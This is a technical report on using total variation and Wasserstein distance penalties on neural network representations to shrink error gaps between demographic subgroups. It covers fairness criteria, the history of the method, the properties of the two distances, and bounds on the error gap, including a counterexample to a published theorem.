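# Total variation and Wasserstein penalties for reducing error gaps between subgroups

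## The problem: a model that errs more for one group than another

A *subgroup error gap* is the absolute difference between a model's average error on one group of people and its average error on another. Total variation and Wasserstein penalties are terms that engineers add to a model's training objective to shrink such a gap. Both act on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a person's data before making a prediction. The penalties grow with the statistical distance between the two groups' representations, so training favours a network in which those representations overlap.

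Deployed systems can have very wide error gaps between groups. NPL (2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, evaluated the face-search software behind the Police National Database. The false positive identification rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, with the software at a lower setting, this rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The AI Incident Database splits the figure for Black subjects into 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The Home Office replied that it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

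False matches can lead to arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that disparities between groups remain in the latest tests by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes differences in false positives to a shift in the distribution of similarity scores between groups, which can happen when the training images under-represent a group. Total variation and Wasserstein penalties are meant to address such differences between distributions.

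### Three criteria on one example

Suppose a hospital's screening program predicts whether a patient has a disease. Two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 500 ill in group 0 and 200 ill in group 1. The *label rate*, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1.

In group 0, the program misses 50 ill patients and wrongly flags 50 healthy ones, for a total of 100 errors, or 10%. In group 1, it misses 80 and wrongly flags 120, for a total of 200 errors, or 20%. The subgroup error gap is 10 percentage points.

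The overall error is 15%, which doesn't show the gap between the groups. If group 1 made up one patient in twenty instead of half, the overall error would be 10.5% and would barely reflect group 1's higher error. Zhao and Gordon (2019) make the general point in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that overall error is an average weighted by group size, so it can stay small while a minority group's error is large.

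Equal treatment could mean several things here. Ŷ denotes the prediction, Y the true label and A the group.

- *Accuracy parity* requires equal error in both groups, which is the same as an error gap of zero.
- *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- *Equalised odds* requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no prediction, that means equal true positive rates (the share of ill patients that the program flags) and equal false positive rates (the share of healthy patients that it flags).

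The table shows the original program, three altered versions of it, and a perfect program. Each cell shows group 0 first and group 1 second.

| Version | Error | Share flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% / 20% | 50% / 24% | 90% / 60% | 10% / 15% | none |
| Equal error | 15% / 15% | 45% / 21% | 80% / 65% | 10% / 10% | accuracy parity |
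| Equal flagging | 22% / 14% | 30% / 30% | 58% / 90% | 2% / 15% | demographic parity |
| Equal odds | 20% / 14% | 40% / 22% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 10% | equalised odds |
| Perfect | 0% / 0% | 50% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | accuracy parity, equalised odds |

The equal-error version has the same overall error as the original, 15%. It closes the gap by making fewer errors on group 1 and more on group 0, where errors rise from 100 to 150. Accuracy parity requires only that the two groups' error rates be equal, however high they are, so anyone who reports a closed gap should also report both rates. The equal-error version also still misses 35% of the ill patients in group 1, against 20% in group 0, but the groups' total errors match because their mixes of mistakes differ.

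A program that made no errors would violate demographic parity, since half of one group is ill and a fifth of the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where they proposed equalised odds as a replacement. They also noted that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group.

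Their paper adds that equalised odds makes accuracy equally high in every group. The table shows that this is wrong when label rates differ. Let p be a group's label rate, FNR the share of its positives that the model misses, and FPR its false positive rate. Then

error = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Under equalised odds FNR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's error from the other's leaves

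error gap = |p₀ − p₁| × |FNR − FPR|.

In the equal-odds version, this product is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is the six-point gap in the table. The gap is zero only if the groups have the same label rate or the model makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. A team that wants equal error but trains for equalised odds may still be left with such a gap.

When the label is a quantity, such as next year's medical spending, the task is *regression* and there are no false positives to compare. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) defines a group's error as the mean squared difference between prediction and truth. If spending is measured in thousands of pounds and a model is off by 1 for everyone in one group and by 2 for everyone in the other, the errors are 1 and 4 and the gap is 3. Squaring makes a few very bad predictions count heavily,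 which matters if one group has more extreme cases.

### Simpler remedies and where they stop

Withholding the group attribute from the model does little to reduce the error gap, because other inputs carry the same information. A postcode or shopping history, for example, can reveal a lot about which group someone belongs to. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings.

Another option is to collect more data on the group that fares worse, but in medicine this is expensive and sometimes impossible, and it often fails to help. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text models on eleven mixes of two subgroups, from 0% to 100% of one of them, while holding the total amount of data fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost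 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Some subgroups that were among the worst served at the start barely improved, however large their share of the data became. The benefit of extra data correlated with the distance between the subgroups' representations in the pre-trained model, measured among examples with the same label.

Hardt and colleagues' remedy adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing its training, for instance by setting a different decision threshold for each group. It takes little compute and works on any model, but it requires each person's group at prediction time, information that many systems don't have.

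### The set-up and the penalised objective

The input X is everything the model receives about a person. A neural network g, called the *encoder*, turns X into a vector of numbers Z = g(X), called the *representation*. A *head* h then turns Z into the prediction Ŷ = h(Z). In an ordinary deep network, the head is the last layer or last few layers, and the encoder is all the layers before it.

Each person's Z is a point in space, so a group forms a cloud of points. The group's distribution is the shape and density of that cloud. In this literature, *alignment* means making two such distributions match, not making an AI system share human values.

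The method trains the encoder and the head together to minimise

prediction error + λ × distance between groups.

The distance compares the distribution of Z in group 0 with its distribution in group 1, and some versions also use the labels. Total variation and Wasserstein are two such distances. The *penalty weight* λ (lambda) is a number that the engineer chooses, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. As λ grows, the two distributions overlap more, but Z retains less predictive information. An encoder that gives every person the same Z has a distance of zero but is useless for prediction, so the prediction term has to counteract the penalty.

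We cannot measure the distance directly when Z is a long vector and the data are finite, so most versions of the method train a second network, the *discriminator*, to predict A from Z. The groups are far apart if it predicts A well, and close if even a good discriminator does no better than chance.

The method needs an input, a label and a group attribute for each person during training, but only the input at prediction time. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) states this explicitly, and Chi and colleagues use the same setup. Because training requires the group attribute, a company that has never recorded its customers' sex or ethnicity cannot compute the penalty or measure the gap.

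The method tries to reduce the error gap indirectly, without including it in the objective. It relies on the argument that groups with similar representations will get predictions of similar quality, which holds only under certain conditions on the labels and on which distributions the penalty compares.

### Where the method came from

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposed that an impartial party build a representation that hides the group, so that any vendor could then train whatever classifier it liked on top. The representation describes each person by a set of probabilities over a fixed list of prototypes, which act as cluster centres, with nearer prototypes getting higher probabilities. The objective is a weighted sum of three terms: the error in predicting the label, the error in reconstructing the input, and a parity term. The parity term is the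 sum, over prototypes, of the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities. If the averages over three prototypes are 50%, 30% and 20% in one group and 30%, 30% and 40% in the other, the sum is 0.4. Half of that, 0.2, is the total variation distance between the two averages. This early work therefore already used a total variation penalty, which was simple to compute because the list of prototypes was short.

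The second network came from a different field, domain adaptation, where researchers train a model on one kind of data, say film reviews, and want it to work on another, say book reviews. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) drew on a theory that bounds the error on the new data by the sum of the error on the old data, a distance between the two kinds of data, and terms for sample size and for how well any single classifier could do on both. They turned this bound into a training method. One classifier predicts the label from the encoder's representation, another predicts the domain, and the encoder learns to help the label classifier while making the domain classifier fail.

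Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, credit that work as their inspiration and replace the domain with the demographic group. They used a deep network instead of the prototypes and a discriminator (their "adversary") instead of the arithmetic. They tested the method by predicting income from census records, with gender as the group attribute, and readmission from hospital records, with race as the attribute. It beat the prototype method in most comparisons. However, it targeted demographic parity, which can be a poor measure of error, as the screening example shows.

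Fairness data have true labels for both groups, whereas Ganin and colleagues had none for their new domain. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) used these labels in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. They wrote a separate discriminator objective for each fairness criterion, and for equalised odds they gave the discriminator the true label along with Z. They also proved that no yes-or-no classifier built on Z can violate the criterion by more than the best discriminator's score. This holds because a classifier that flags the groups at different rates can itself be used to predict group membership, and the best discriminator must do so at least as well.

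The main reason to penalise the representation rather than the predictions is that other classifiers may later be trained on it. Madras and colleagues compared both approaches on insurance records, grouping patients by age. They trained encoders to predict one medical condition, froze them, and fitted ordinary classifiers for ten other conditions. The encoder trained with a discriminator gave the smallest equalised-odds violation on seven of the ten. When the fairness penalty applied only to the network's outputs, the new classifiers were, on average, about as unfair as those built on a network with no penalty. The advantage of penalising the representation is less clear for a team that will use only one classifier.

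A little later, researchers began to target equal error directly. Zhao and colleagues used one discriminator for each label value, aiming for both accuracy parity and equalised odds. This works for yes-or-no labels, but a regression label can take infinitely many values, so it is impossible to train a discriminator for each. Chi and colleagues instead compared the groups' joint distributions of representation and label. They proved a bound that relates the error gap to differences between the groups' distributions. They also built one version of their method on total variation and another on Wasserstein distance, and tested both on five datasets.

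More recent work still uses the Wasserstein distance, but often without the penalty. A method called repair computes the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the groups' distributions, and moves each group's data onto it before a classifier is trained. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) extends repair from features alone to features and labels jointly, much as Chi and colleagues did with representations. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), non-neural methods of computing the barycentre tended to improve fairness but lose accuracy, while neural methods tended to keep accuracy but leave some unfairness. For classification, both papers measure fairness as the ratio of the two groups' positive-prediction rates, which is a form of demographic parity. The equal-flagging version of the screening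 program would score perfectly on that measure despite its error gap of eight points.

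## What total variation and Wasserstein distance measure

P is the distribution of the representation Z in group 0, and Q is its distribution in group 1. A penalty on the representation measures the distance between P and Q as a single number. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are both zero when P and Q are identical, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, total variation can be at its maximum while Wasserstein distance is close to zero.

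### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* (TV) is

TV(P, Q) = sup over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

An event is any yes-or-no condition on Z, such as "the first coordinate is above 2". A certain share of each group meets the condition, and TV is the largest difference between the two shares across all events. ("Sup", short for supremum, means the maximum, or the limit that the differences approach if no event reaches it.) TV ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when some condition holds for all of one group and none of the other.

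The probabilities from the prototype example can also describe a Z with three possible values: 50%, 30% and 20% in group 0, and 30%, 30% and 40% in group 1. The probability of the event "Z takes the third value" differs by 0.2 between the groups. Adding the second value to the event leaves the difference at 0.2, and adding the first reduces it to zero. The largest difference is 0.2, so this definition gives the same TV as before.

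Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give an equivalent definition of TV. We draw one person from each group and may link the draws in any way that preserves each group's distribution. TV is the lowest probability, over all such links, that the two people have different representations. In the example, the two representations match 80% of the time under the best link.

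Some authors define TV as twice this quantity, so that it ranges from 0 to 2, as in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009). Comparing published values therefore requires checking which definition each source uses.

### Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* (W1) is

W1(P, Q) = inf over transport plans of the average distance between X and Y,

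where X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. Think of P as a pile of sand and Q as the shape it has to become. A transport plan lists how much sand to move from each point to each other point, and its cost is the average distance moved. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan ("inf", or infimum, is the counterpart of sup for minimums). Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, who used it to train image generators, also call it the earth mover's distance.

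If the three values in the example lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the optimal plan moves 20% of the mass from 0 to 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the third value were at 10 instead, the Wasserstein distance would be 2. TV would still be 0.2, because it depends only on the probabilities and not on where the values lie.

When Z is a vector, the designer must also choose how to measure the distance between two points. Straight-line distance is one option. Chi and colleagues use the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

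A second formula gives the same number without any transport plan:

The Wasserstein distance W1(P, Q) is the largest value that the average of f(Z) in group 0 minus the average of f(Z) in group 1 can take, over all functions f with slope at most 1.

The function f assigns a number to every possible representation. "Slope at most 1", or 1-Lipschitz, means that the values of f at any two points a distance d apart differ by at most d. W1 is the largest possible difference between the groups' averages of f across all such functions.

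The two formulas are equal by the *Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality* theorem. Half of the theorem is easy to prove. For any transport plan and any f of slope at most 1, the difference between the groups' averages of f equals the average of f(X) − f(Y) over the pairs in the plan. For each pair, f(X) − f(Y) is at most the distance between X and Y, so the difference can't exceed the plan's average distance. The harder half shows that the largest such difference equals the smallest average distance. In the example, f(z) = z averages 0.7 in group 0 and 1.1 in group 1. The difference of 0.4 equals the average distance in the plan above, so no plan has a smaller one.

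Arjovsky and colleagues chose the second formula because the search over plans was intractable for their purposes, whereas a neural network can approximate f.

TV can also be written as the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of a function, over all functions with values between 0 and 1. These functions may jump anywhere. W1 instead uses functions that may take any value, as long as their values at two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. Sriperumbudur and colleagues study the whole family of such distances, called integral probability metrics.

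### Single points and bell curves

If everyone in group 0 has Z = 0 and everyone in group 1 has Z = t, for some nonzero t, then the event "Z = 0" has probability 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. TV is therefore 1 whether t is 10 or 0.01. W1 is |t|, because all the mass must move that distance. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) works through the case t = 10 with the duality formula, where the slope limit means f(0) − f(10) is at most 10, and f(x) = −x reaches that value.

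The same happens with less artificial distributions if they are thin enough not to overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues take two parallel line segments a distance θ apart, with each group spread evenly along one of them. TV is 1 for every nonzero θ, while W1 is |θ|. If an encoder moves the segments together, W1 falls steadily but TV stays at 1 until they coincide, so a penalty on the exact TV would give the encoder no gradient to follow. Chi and colleagues consider this an advantage of W1 for optimisation. But *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, warns that a better signal does not guarantee that a neural network has found the best f.

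Now let the groups overlap. Suppose Z is a single number that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with means of 0 and 1. The two curves cross once, at the midpoint 0.5, and group 0 is denser everywhere below it. The event with the largest difference is therefore "Z is below 0.5". Its probability is 69% in group 0 and 31% in group 1, so TV is about 0.38. In general,

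TV = 2Φ(δ / 2σ) − 1,

where δ is the distance between the means, σ is the shared standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

W1 is the distance between the means. Moving every point by 1 turns one curve into the other, and the function f(z) = z shows that no plan has a smaller average move.

| Group 0 | Group 1 | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0 | Everyone at 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
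| Everyone at 0 | Everyone at 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Bell curve, mean 0 | Bell curve, mean 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Bell curve, mean 0 | Bell curve, mean 5 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Bell curve, mean 0 | Bell curve, mean 10 | almost 1 | 10 |

The formula for TV also covers vectors if both groups have the same spread in every direction. A proof in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) rotates the axes until the difference between the means lies along one of them. Rotation doesn't change TV, and the other coordinates then have the same distribution in both groups, so TV depends only on the coordinate along that axis.

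Small differences in many features can add up to a large TV. Suppose Z has 100 independent features, and the groups' means differ by half a standard deviation on each. The TV for any one feature is about 0.20, but the straight-line distance between the two mean vectors is 5, so the TV for the whole vector is 0.99. W1 is 5 using straight-line distance and 50 if we add up the coordinate differences. A team that checks features one at a time could miss nearly all of this separation.

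### The scale problem

Multiplying every feature by 0.1 changes W1 but not TV. The bell curves with means 1 apart now have means 0.1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1, so W1 falls from 1 to 0.1. The event whose probability differs most between the groups changes from "Z is below 0.5" to "Z is below 0.05", but the same people satisfy it, so TV is still 0.38.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, treat this sensitivity to scale as an advantage. When predicting a song's release year, for example, a miss of one year should count for less than a miss of ten. A learned representation has no such natural units, so the encoder can shrink its features tenfold while the head multiplies its weights by ten. This cuts the W1 penalty to a tenth without changing any prediction or making the groups harder to tell apart. *Robust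 Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes this "scaling ambiguity" in a related method that trains one model for several environments. A falling W1 during training is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless something fixes the scale of the features.

Normalising the representation is one way to keep its scale from affecting W1. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016), which uses W1 to compare the representations of treated and untreated people, assumes a normalised representation and shows that W1 otherwise grows in proportion to the scale. *AdvFD* (2026) addresses the same problem with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features. It whitens the features, giving them zero mean, unit variance and no correlation with one another. For a fairness penalty, the normalisation should use statistics computed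 from both groups together. Normalising each group separately would remove the difference in means, so the penalty could not measure it, and would require knowing each person's group at prediction time.

Limiting the slope of the head also helps keep the network from lowering W1 just by shrinking its features. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes, a limit on all of a network's weights also limits its slope. The head then can't fully undo a large shrinkage, so shrinking the features eventually increases the prediction error. A designer can also track the head's slope multiplied by W1. Rescaling the features doesn't change this product, because features ten times smaller need a head ten times steeper to give the same predictions.

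### What a small distance guarantees

TV determines how well anyone can guess a person's group from Z. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares: the share of group 0 that a guesser identifies correctly and the share of group 1. Suppose the guesser answers "group 0" whenever Z falls in some region E. Its balanced accuracy is

½ [P(E) + 1 − Q(E)] = ½ [1 + P(E) − Q(E)].

The best choice of E makes P(E) − Q(E) as large as possible, and that maximum is TV. So

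best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove the same identity in terms of error, where the lowest balanced error is (1 − TV)/2. For the bell curves with means 1 apart, the best possible guesser reaches 69%. With means 5 apart, it reaches 99%. Ordinary accuracy would not work in this formula: if 95% of people belong to group 0, a guesser that always answers "group 0" is right 95% of the time, yet its balanced accuracy is 50%. An auditor can use the identity in reverse, because any guesser's balanced accuracy sets a minimum for TV.

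A small Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) does not ensure that the groups are hard to tell apart. If everyone in one group has the value 0 and everyone in the other has 0.01, W1 is only 0.01, but anyone who sees a person's value can still identify their group.

Both distances limit how much a function's average can differ between the groups:

difference in averages ≤ (largest value of f − smallest value of f) × TV,

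difference in averages ≤ L × W1, if f has slope at most L.

The first inequality follows from shifting and rescaling f so that its values lie between 0 and 1, and the second from dividing f by L. Each resulting function belongs to the class that defines the corresponding distance.

Let f be a classifier that outputs 1 for people it selects and 0 for everyone else. Because its outputs differ by at most 1, the shares selected in the two groups differ by at most TV. This gives a designer a target for TV. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a classifier selects 20% of the less favoured group and TV is 0.05, it selects at most 25% of the other group, which just meets the rule. Del Barrio and colleagues derive the general version of this bound. If the classifier selected only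 4% of the less favoured group, TV would have to be at most 0.01 to guarantee that it meets the rule.

For W1, suppose the head is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features and squashes it into a score between 0 and 1. The squashing function's slope is never more than 1/4, so the head's slope is at most a quarter of the length of its weight vector. If that length is 2 and W1 is 0.1, the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The slope and W1 must use the same notion of distance, so if W1 adds up absolute coordinate differences, the largest absolute weight replaces the vector's length.

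In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn interpret f, when the distance compares predictions, as a utility function that describes how much a person benefits from a given prediction. A distance of at most ε then means that the groups' average benefits differ by at most ε for every utility function in the class. TV covers benefits that jump at a cut-off, such as a loan that a bank grants or refuses, while W1 covers benefits that change gradually, such as a salary.

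The inequalities above do not by themselves bound the subgroup error gap, because they concern functions of Z alone, and whether a prediction is wrong also depends on the person's true label. To bound an error gap, a designer has to apply them to people who share a label, or to the joint distribution of Z and the label.

### Why one distance bounds the other only in one direction

If all representations lie within a region of diameter D, meaning that no two points in it are more than D apart, then

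W1 ≤ D × TV.

Gibbs and Su's proof uses the definition of TV through pairs. They choose the pairing of the two groups that produces the most identical pairs and treat it as a transport plan. Identical pairs require no movement, and the remaining fraction, TV, moves a distance of at most D. Jacobs (2024), in *Drawing with Distance*, shows that for discrete distributions, D need only span the values that occur.

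For a representation with 64 features between −1 and 1, the straight-line diameter is 16, so a TV of 0.05 guarantees only that W1 is at most 0.8. If the features are unbounded, a small TV does not limit W1. For example, if everyone is at 0 except for 1% of group 1, who are at 100, then TV is 0.01 and W1 is 1. As that 1% moves further out, W1 grows without limit while TV stays at 0.01.

No multiple of W1 bounds TV in the same way. The two single points show this, since W1 shrinks to zero with t while TV stays at 1. Such a bound also fails for distributions that overlap everywhere. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with a rippled one, whose density is 1 + sin(2πnx). As n grows, the ripples narrow and the mass travels a shorter distance from each crest to the nearest trough. W1 is 1/(2πn), which is 0.16 for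 one ripple and 0.0016 for a hundred. TV is 1/π, or about 0.32, for any number of ripples, because the total excess mass in the crests stays the same.

Methods for repairing data show the same difference. One kind of partial repair moves every point part of the way towards a common distribution. If two groups at 0 and t each move halfway to the midpoint, W1 halves but TV remains 1. Random repair, which del Barrio and colleagues proposed, picks people at random and repairs their data completely. If it picks half of each group, those halves follow the same distribution, and TV is at most 0.5. The *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) says that random repair controls TV more tightly for this reason. It also says that lenders could not use such a method, because they may not introduce randomness into the input data or use the protected attribute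 in training or prediction. The ban on using the attribute in training would also rule out TV and Wasserstein penalties.

W1 does bound TV in some special cases. If Z can take only finitely many values, TV is at most W1 divided by the smallest distance between two of them. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) cites a result that W1 also bounds the TV between two distributions after they are smoothed by adding noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every feature, and W1 measured in straight-line distance, the TV afterwards is at most about 0.4 × W1/σ. For example, if W1 is 0.02, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 brings TV below 0.08. The noise also removes information that the head could have used for prediction.

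### When to use which

TV suits a team that will hand the representation to others without knowing how they will use it, because the guarantee covers every classifier anyone might later build on Z, including those with sharp cut-offs. Alloula and colleagues rely on this generality to prove that if TV between the groups' representations is small among people with the same label, then retraining a model's last layer on a different mix of the groups can do little to change one group's accuracy separately from the others'. del Barrio and colleagues call TV the natural distance for fairness but say it is hard to compute, which is why earlier work turned to Wasserstein distance.

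W1 suits a team that controls the head and knows its slope. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague, 2026) proves that a network built from smooth curves called splines has a limited slope on a bounded set of inputs. The proof doesn't calculate that limit, which a designer needs to turn W1 into a guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if someone replaces the head with a steeper one.

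Even with a smooth head, W1 limits only the difference in average scores, but many systems apply a threshold to the score to make a decision. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.49 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.51. W1 between the scores is 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all of group 1 and nobody in group 0. W1 therefore works better when the score itself is the output, as in a forecast of medical spending, than when the system makes a yes-or-no decision.

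## How much of the gap alignment can remove

For models that predict a quantity, Chi and colleagues give a lower bound on the two groups' total error and an upper bound on the error gap between them. The lower bound implies that making the groups' predictions alike reduces accuracy when their true labels differ. The upper bound splits the gap into a part due to different labels, which training can't change, and a part due to different predictions for people with the same label, which alignment can remove. The upper bound is false as printed, but a small change corrects it and keeps the same split.

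Error here means mean squared error unless stated otherwise, and Err₀ and Err₁ are the errors of the two groups.

### What it costs to make predictions alike

Within one group, pairing each person's label with the model's prediction for that person gives a transport plan between the labels and the predictions. The average distance this plan moves mass is the average absolute error. W1 is the smallest average distance over all transport plans, so it is at most the average absolute error. By Jensen's inequality (the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares), the average absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error.

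W1 also obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from group 0's labels to group 1's labels is no longer than the route through the two sets of predictions:

W1(labels) ≤ √Err₀ + W1(predictions) + √Err₁.

Here W1(labels) is the distance between the two groups' label distributions, and W1(predictions) is the distance between their prediction distributions. Since (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), it follows that

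Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ [W1(labels) − W1(predictions)]²

whenever the difference in brackets is positive. A perfect model's predictions are exactly as far apart as the labels, so for that model the bound is zero. It is highest when both groups' predictions have the same distribution.

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) gives an example that meets this bound exactly. Applied to medical spending, the example has the same distribution of inputs in both groups, but a patient in group 1 costs £2,000 more than a patient in group 0 with the same inputs. A model that doesn't see the group must predict the same amount for both patients. In thousands of pounds, W1(labels) is 2 and W1(predictions) is 0, so the two groups' errors add up to at least 2. Predicting the midpoint gives an error of 1 in each group, so there is no gap.

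Suppose that group 0 makes up 90% of the patients. The predictions with the lowest overall error are then £200 too high for group 0 and £1,800 too low for group 1. The errors are 0.04 and 3.24, so the gap is 3.2, although the groups' predictions still have identical distributions. The overall error is 0.36, compared with 1 when the groups are the same size.

In the example with equal group sizes, the groups differ both in their labels and in their representations among people with the same label, yet the model with the lowest overall error has no gap. Chi and colleagues conclude from their bounds that either difference makes a gap inevitable in a model trained for the lowest overall error, but this doesn't follow, because an upper bound only limits how large the gap can be.

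When predictions have the same distribution in both groups, Zhao proves a more general lower bound that covers other measures of error. For root mean squared error, the bound replaces W1 with W2, the root of the mean squared distance that mass moves. This makes a large difference for yes-or-no labels. In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women have a positive label, a difference of 19.9 percentage points before rounding. Turning one label distribution into the other moves 19.9% of the mass a distance of 1, so W1 is 0.199 but W2 is √0.199, or 0.446. With identical prediction distributions, the two groups' total error is at least 0.02 by the bound from Chi and colleagues and at least 0.10 by Zhao's.

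The figure of 0.10 is the best possible. A model given everyone's label and sex could rank the people of each sex with high earners first, then predict 1 for the top 11.4%, ½ for the next 19.9% and 0 for the rest. Its predictions for the middle band would be off by ½ in both groups, giving an error of 0.05 in each.

A team can estimate the bound before training, because it depends only on the labels. Zhao shows that the correction for sampling error in the W1 version of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the sample.

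Partial alignment is much cheaper. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, find the best predictions when the designer caps the distance between the groups' predictions instead of requiring it to be zero, for models that may use the group attribute. With a cap of ε on W2, the best solution shrinks the difference between the groups by the same factor at every rank. The overall error then rises by

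r₀ × r₁ × (W2 − ε)²,

where r₀ and r₁ are the groups' shares of the population and W2 is the distance between their predictions before the adjustment. If two equally large groups have predictions 2 apart at every rank, removing the difference adds 1 to the error, while halving it adds only 0.25.

The choice of distance also affects who benefits. Suppose the groups' predictions differ by 1 in the lower half of the ranks and by 3 in the upper half. Under a W1 cap of 1, Wang and colleagues' solution subtracts the same amount from every difference, stopping at zero, which leaves differences of 0 and 2. A cap of 1 on the largest difference leaves 1 and 1. The average difference is 1 in both cases, but the W1 cap leaves a larger difference in the upper half.

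### The printed bound on the gap

Chi and colleagues' upper bound, their Theorem 3.2, assumes that all labels and predictions lie between −M and M. It states that

error gap ≤ 8M² × TV(labels) + 3M × D.

TV(labels) is the total variation distance between the groups' label distributions. D is the absolute difference between the two groups' mean predictions for people with the same label, averaged over all labels. The average uses whichever group's label distribution gives the smaller result. Chi and colleagues note that TV(labels) is constant for a given dataset, so training can only reduce D.

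D compares only means, and errors in opposite directions cancel in a mean. Suppose everyone's true label is 0. The model predicts 0 for everyone in group 0, but in group 1 it predicts M for half the people and −M for the other half. TV(labels) is 0 because the label distributions are identical, and D is 0 because the mean prediction is 0 in both groups. The theorem then implies that there is no gap, but the error is 0 in group 0 and M² in group 1, so the gap is M².

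The proof mishandles squared predictions. It expands the squared error into Ŷ² − 2YŶ + Y² and bounds the difference between the groups for each part. For Ŷ², it replaces one factor of Ŷ with its largest possible value, M. The resulting claim is that, among people with the same label, the groups' averages of Ŷ² differ by at most M times the difference between their averages of Ŷ. This replacement is valid for a single average of non-negative predictions, but not for the difference between two averages. In the example, the averages of Ŷ² are 0 and M², while the averages of Ŷ are both 0.

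The theorem holds for classifiers that output only 0 or 1, because Ŷ² then equals Ŷ. It can fail for scores and quantities, which are the subject of the paper. The version that Chi and colleagues published at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning has the same inequality, and there appears to be no published correction. The counterexample above and the repair below are original to this report.

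*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2025) sorts fairness criteria for regression into those that compare averages and those that compare whole distributions. Accuracy parity compares averages, but guaranteeing it by aligning predictions requires aligning more than the predictions' averages.

### A bound that holds

Let e₀(y) be the average squared error among people in group 0 with label y, and let e₁(y) be the same for group 1. Each group's overall error is the average of its e(y) over its own labels. The groups can therefore differ in their distribution of labels and in their errors at each label, and the proof changes one of these at a time.

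1. Start with group 0's error and replace its label distribution with group 1's, keeping e₀(y) the same. A squared error lies between 0 and 4M², so the average changes by at most 4M² × TV(labels). This is the inequality for TV from the previous section, applied to labels.
2. Keep group 1's labels and replace e₀(y) with e₁(y). For a fixed label y, the slope of (Ŷ − y)² as a function of Ŷ is at most 4M. By the inequality for W1, the average error at that label changes by at most 4M times the W1 distance between the two groups' predictions for people with that label.

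The result is group 1's error, so

error gap ≤ 4M² × TV(labels) + 4M × (average within-label W1 between predictions).

The average is over group 1's labels. Starting from group 1 instead gives the same bound with an average over group 0's labels, so the smaller of the two applies. If a label occurs in only one group, its within-label distance can be set to zero, because the first term already accounts for those people.

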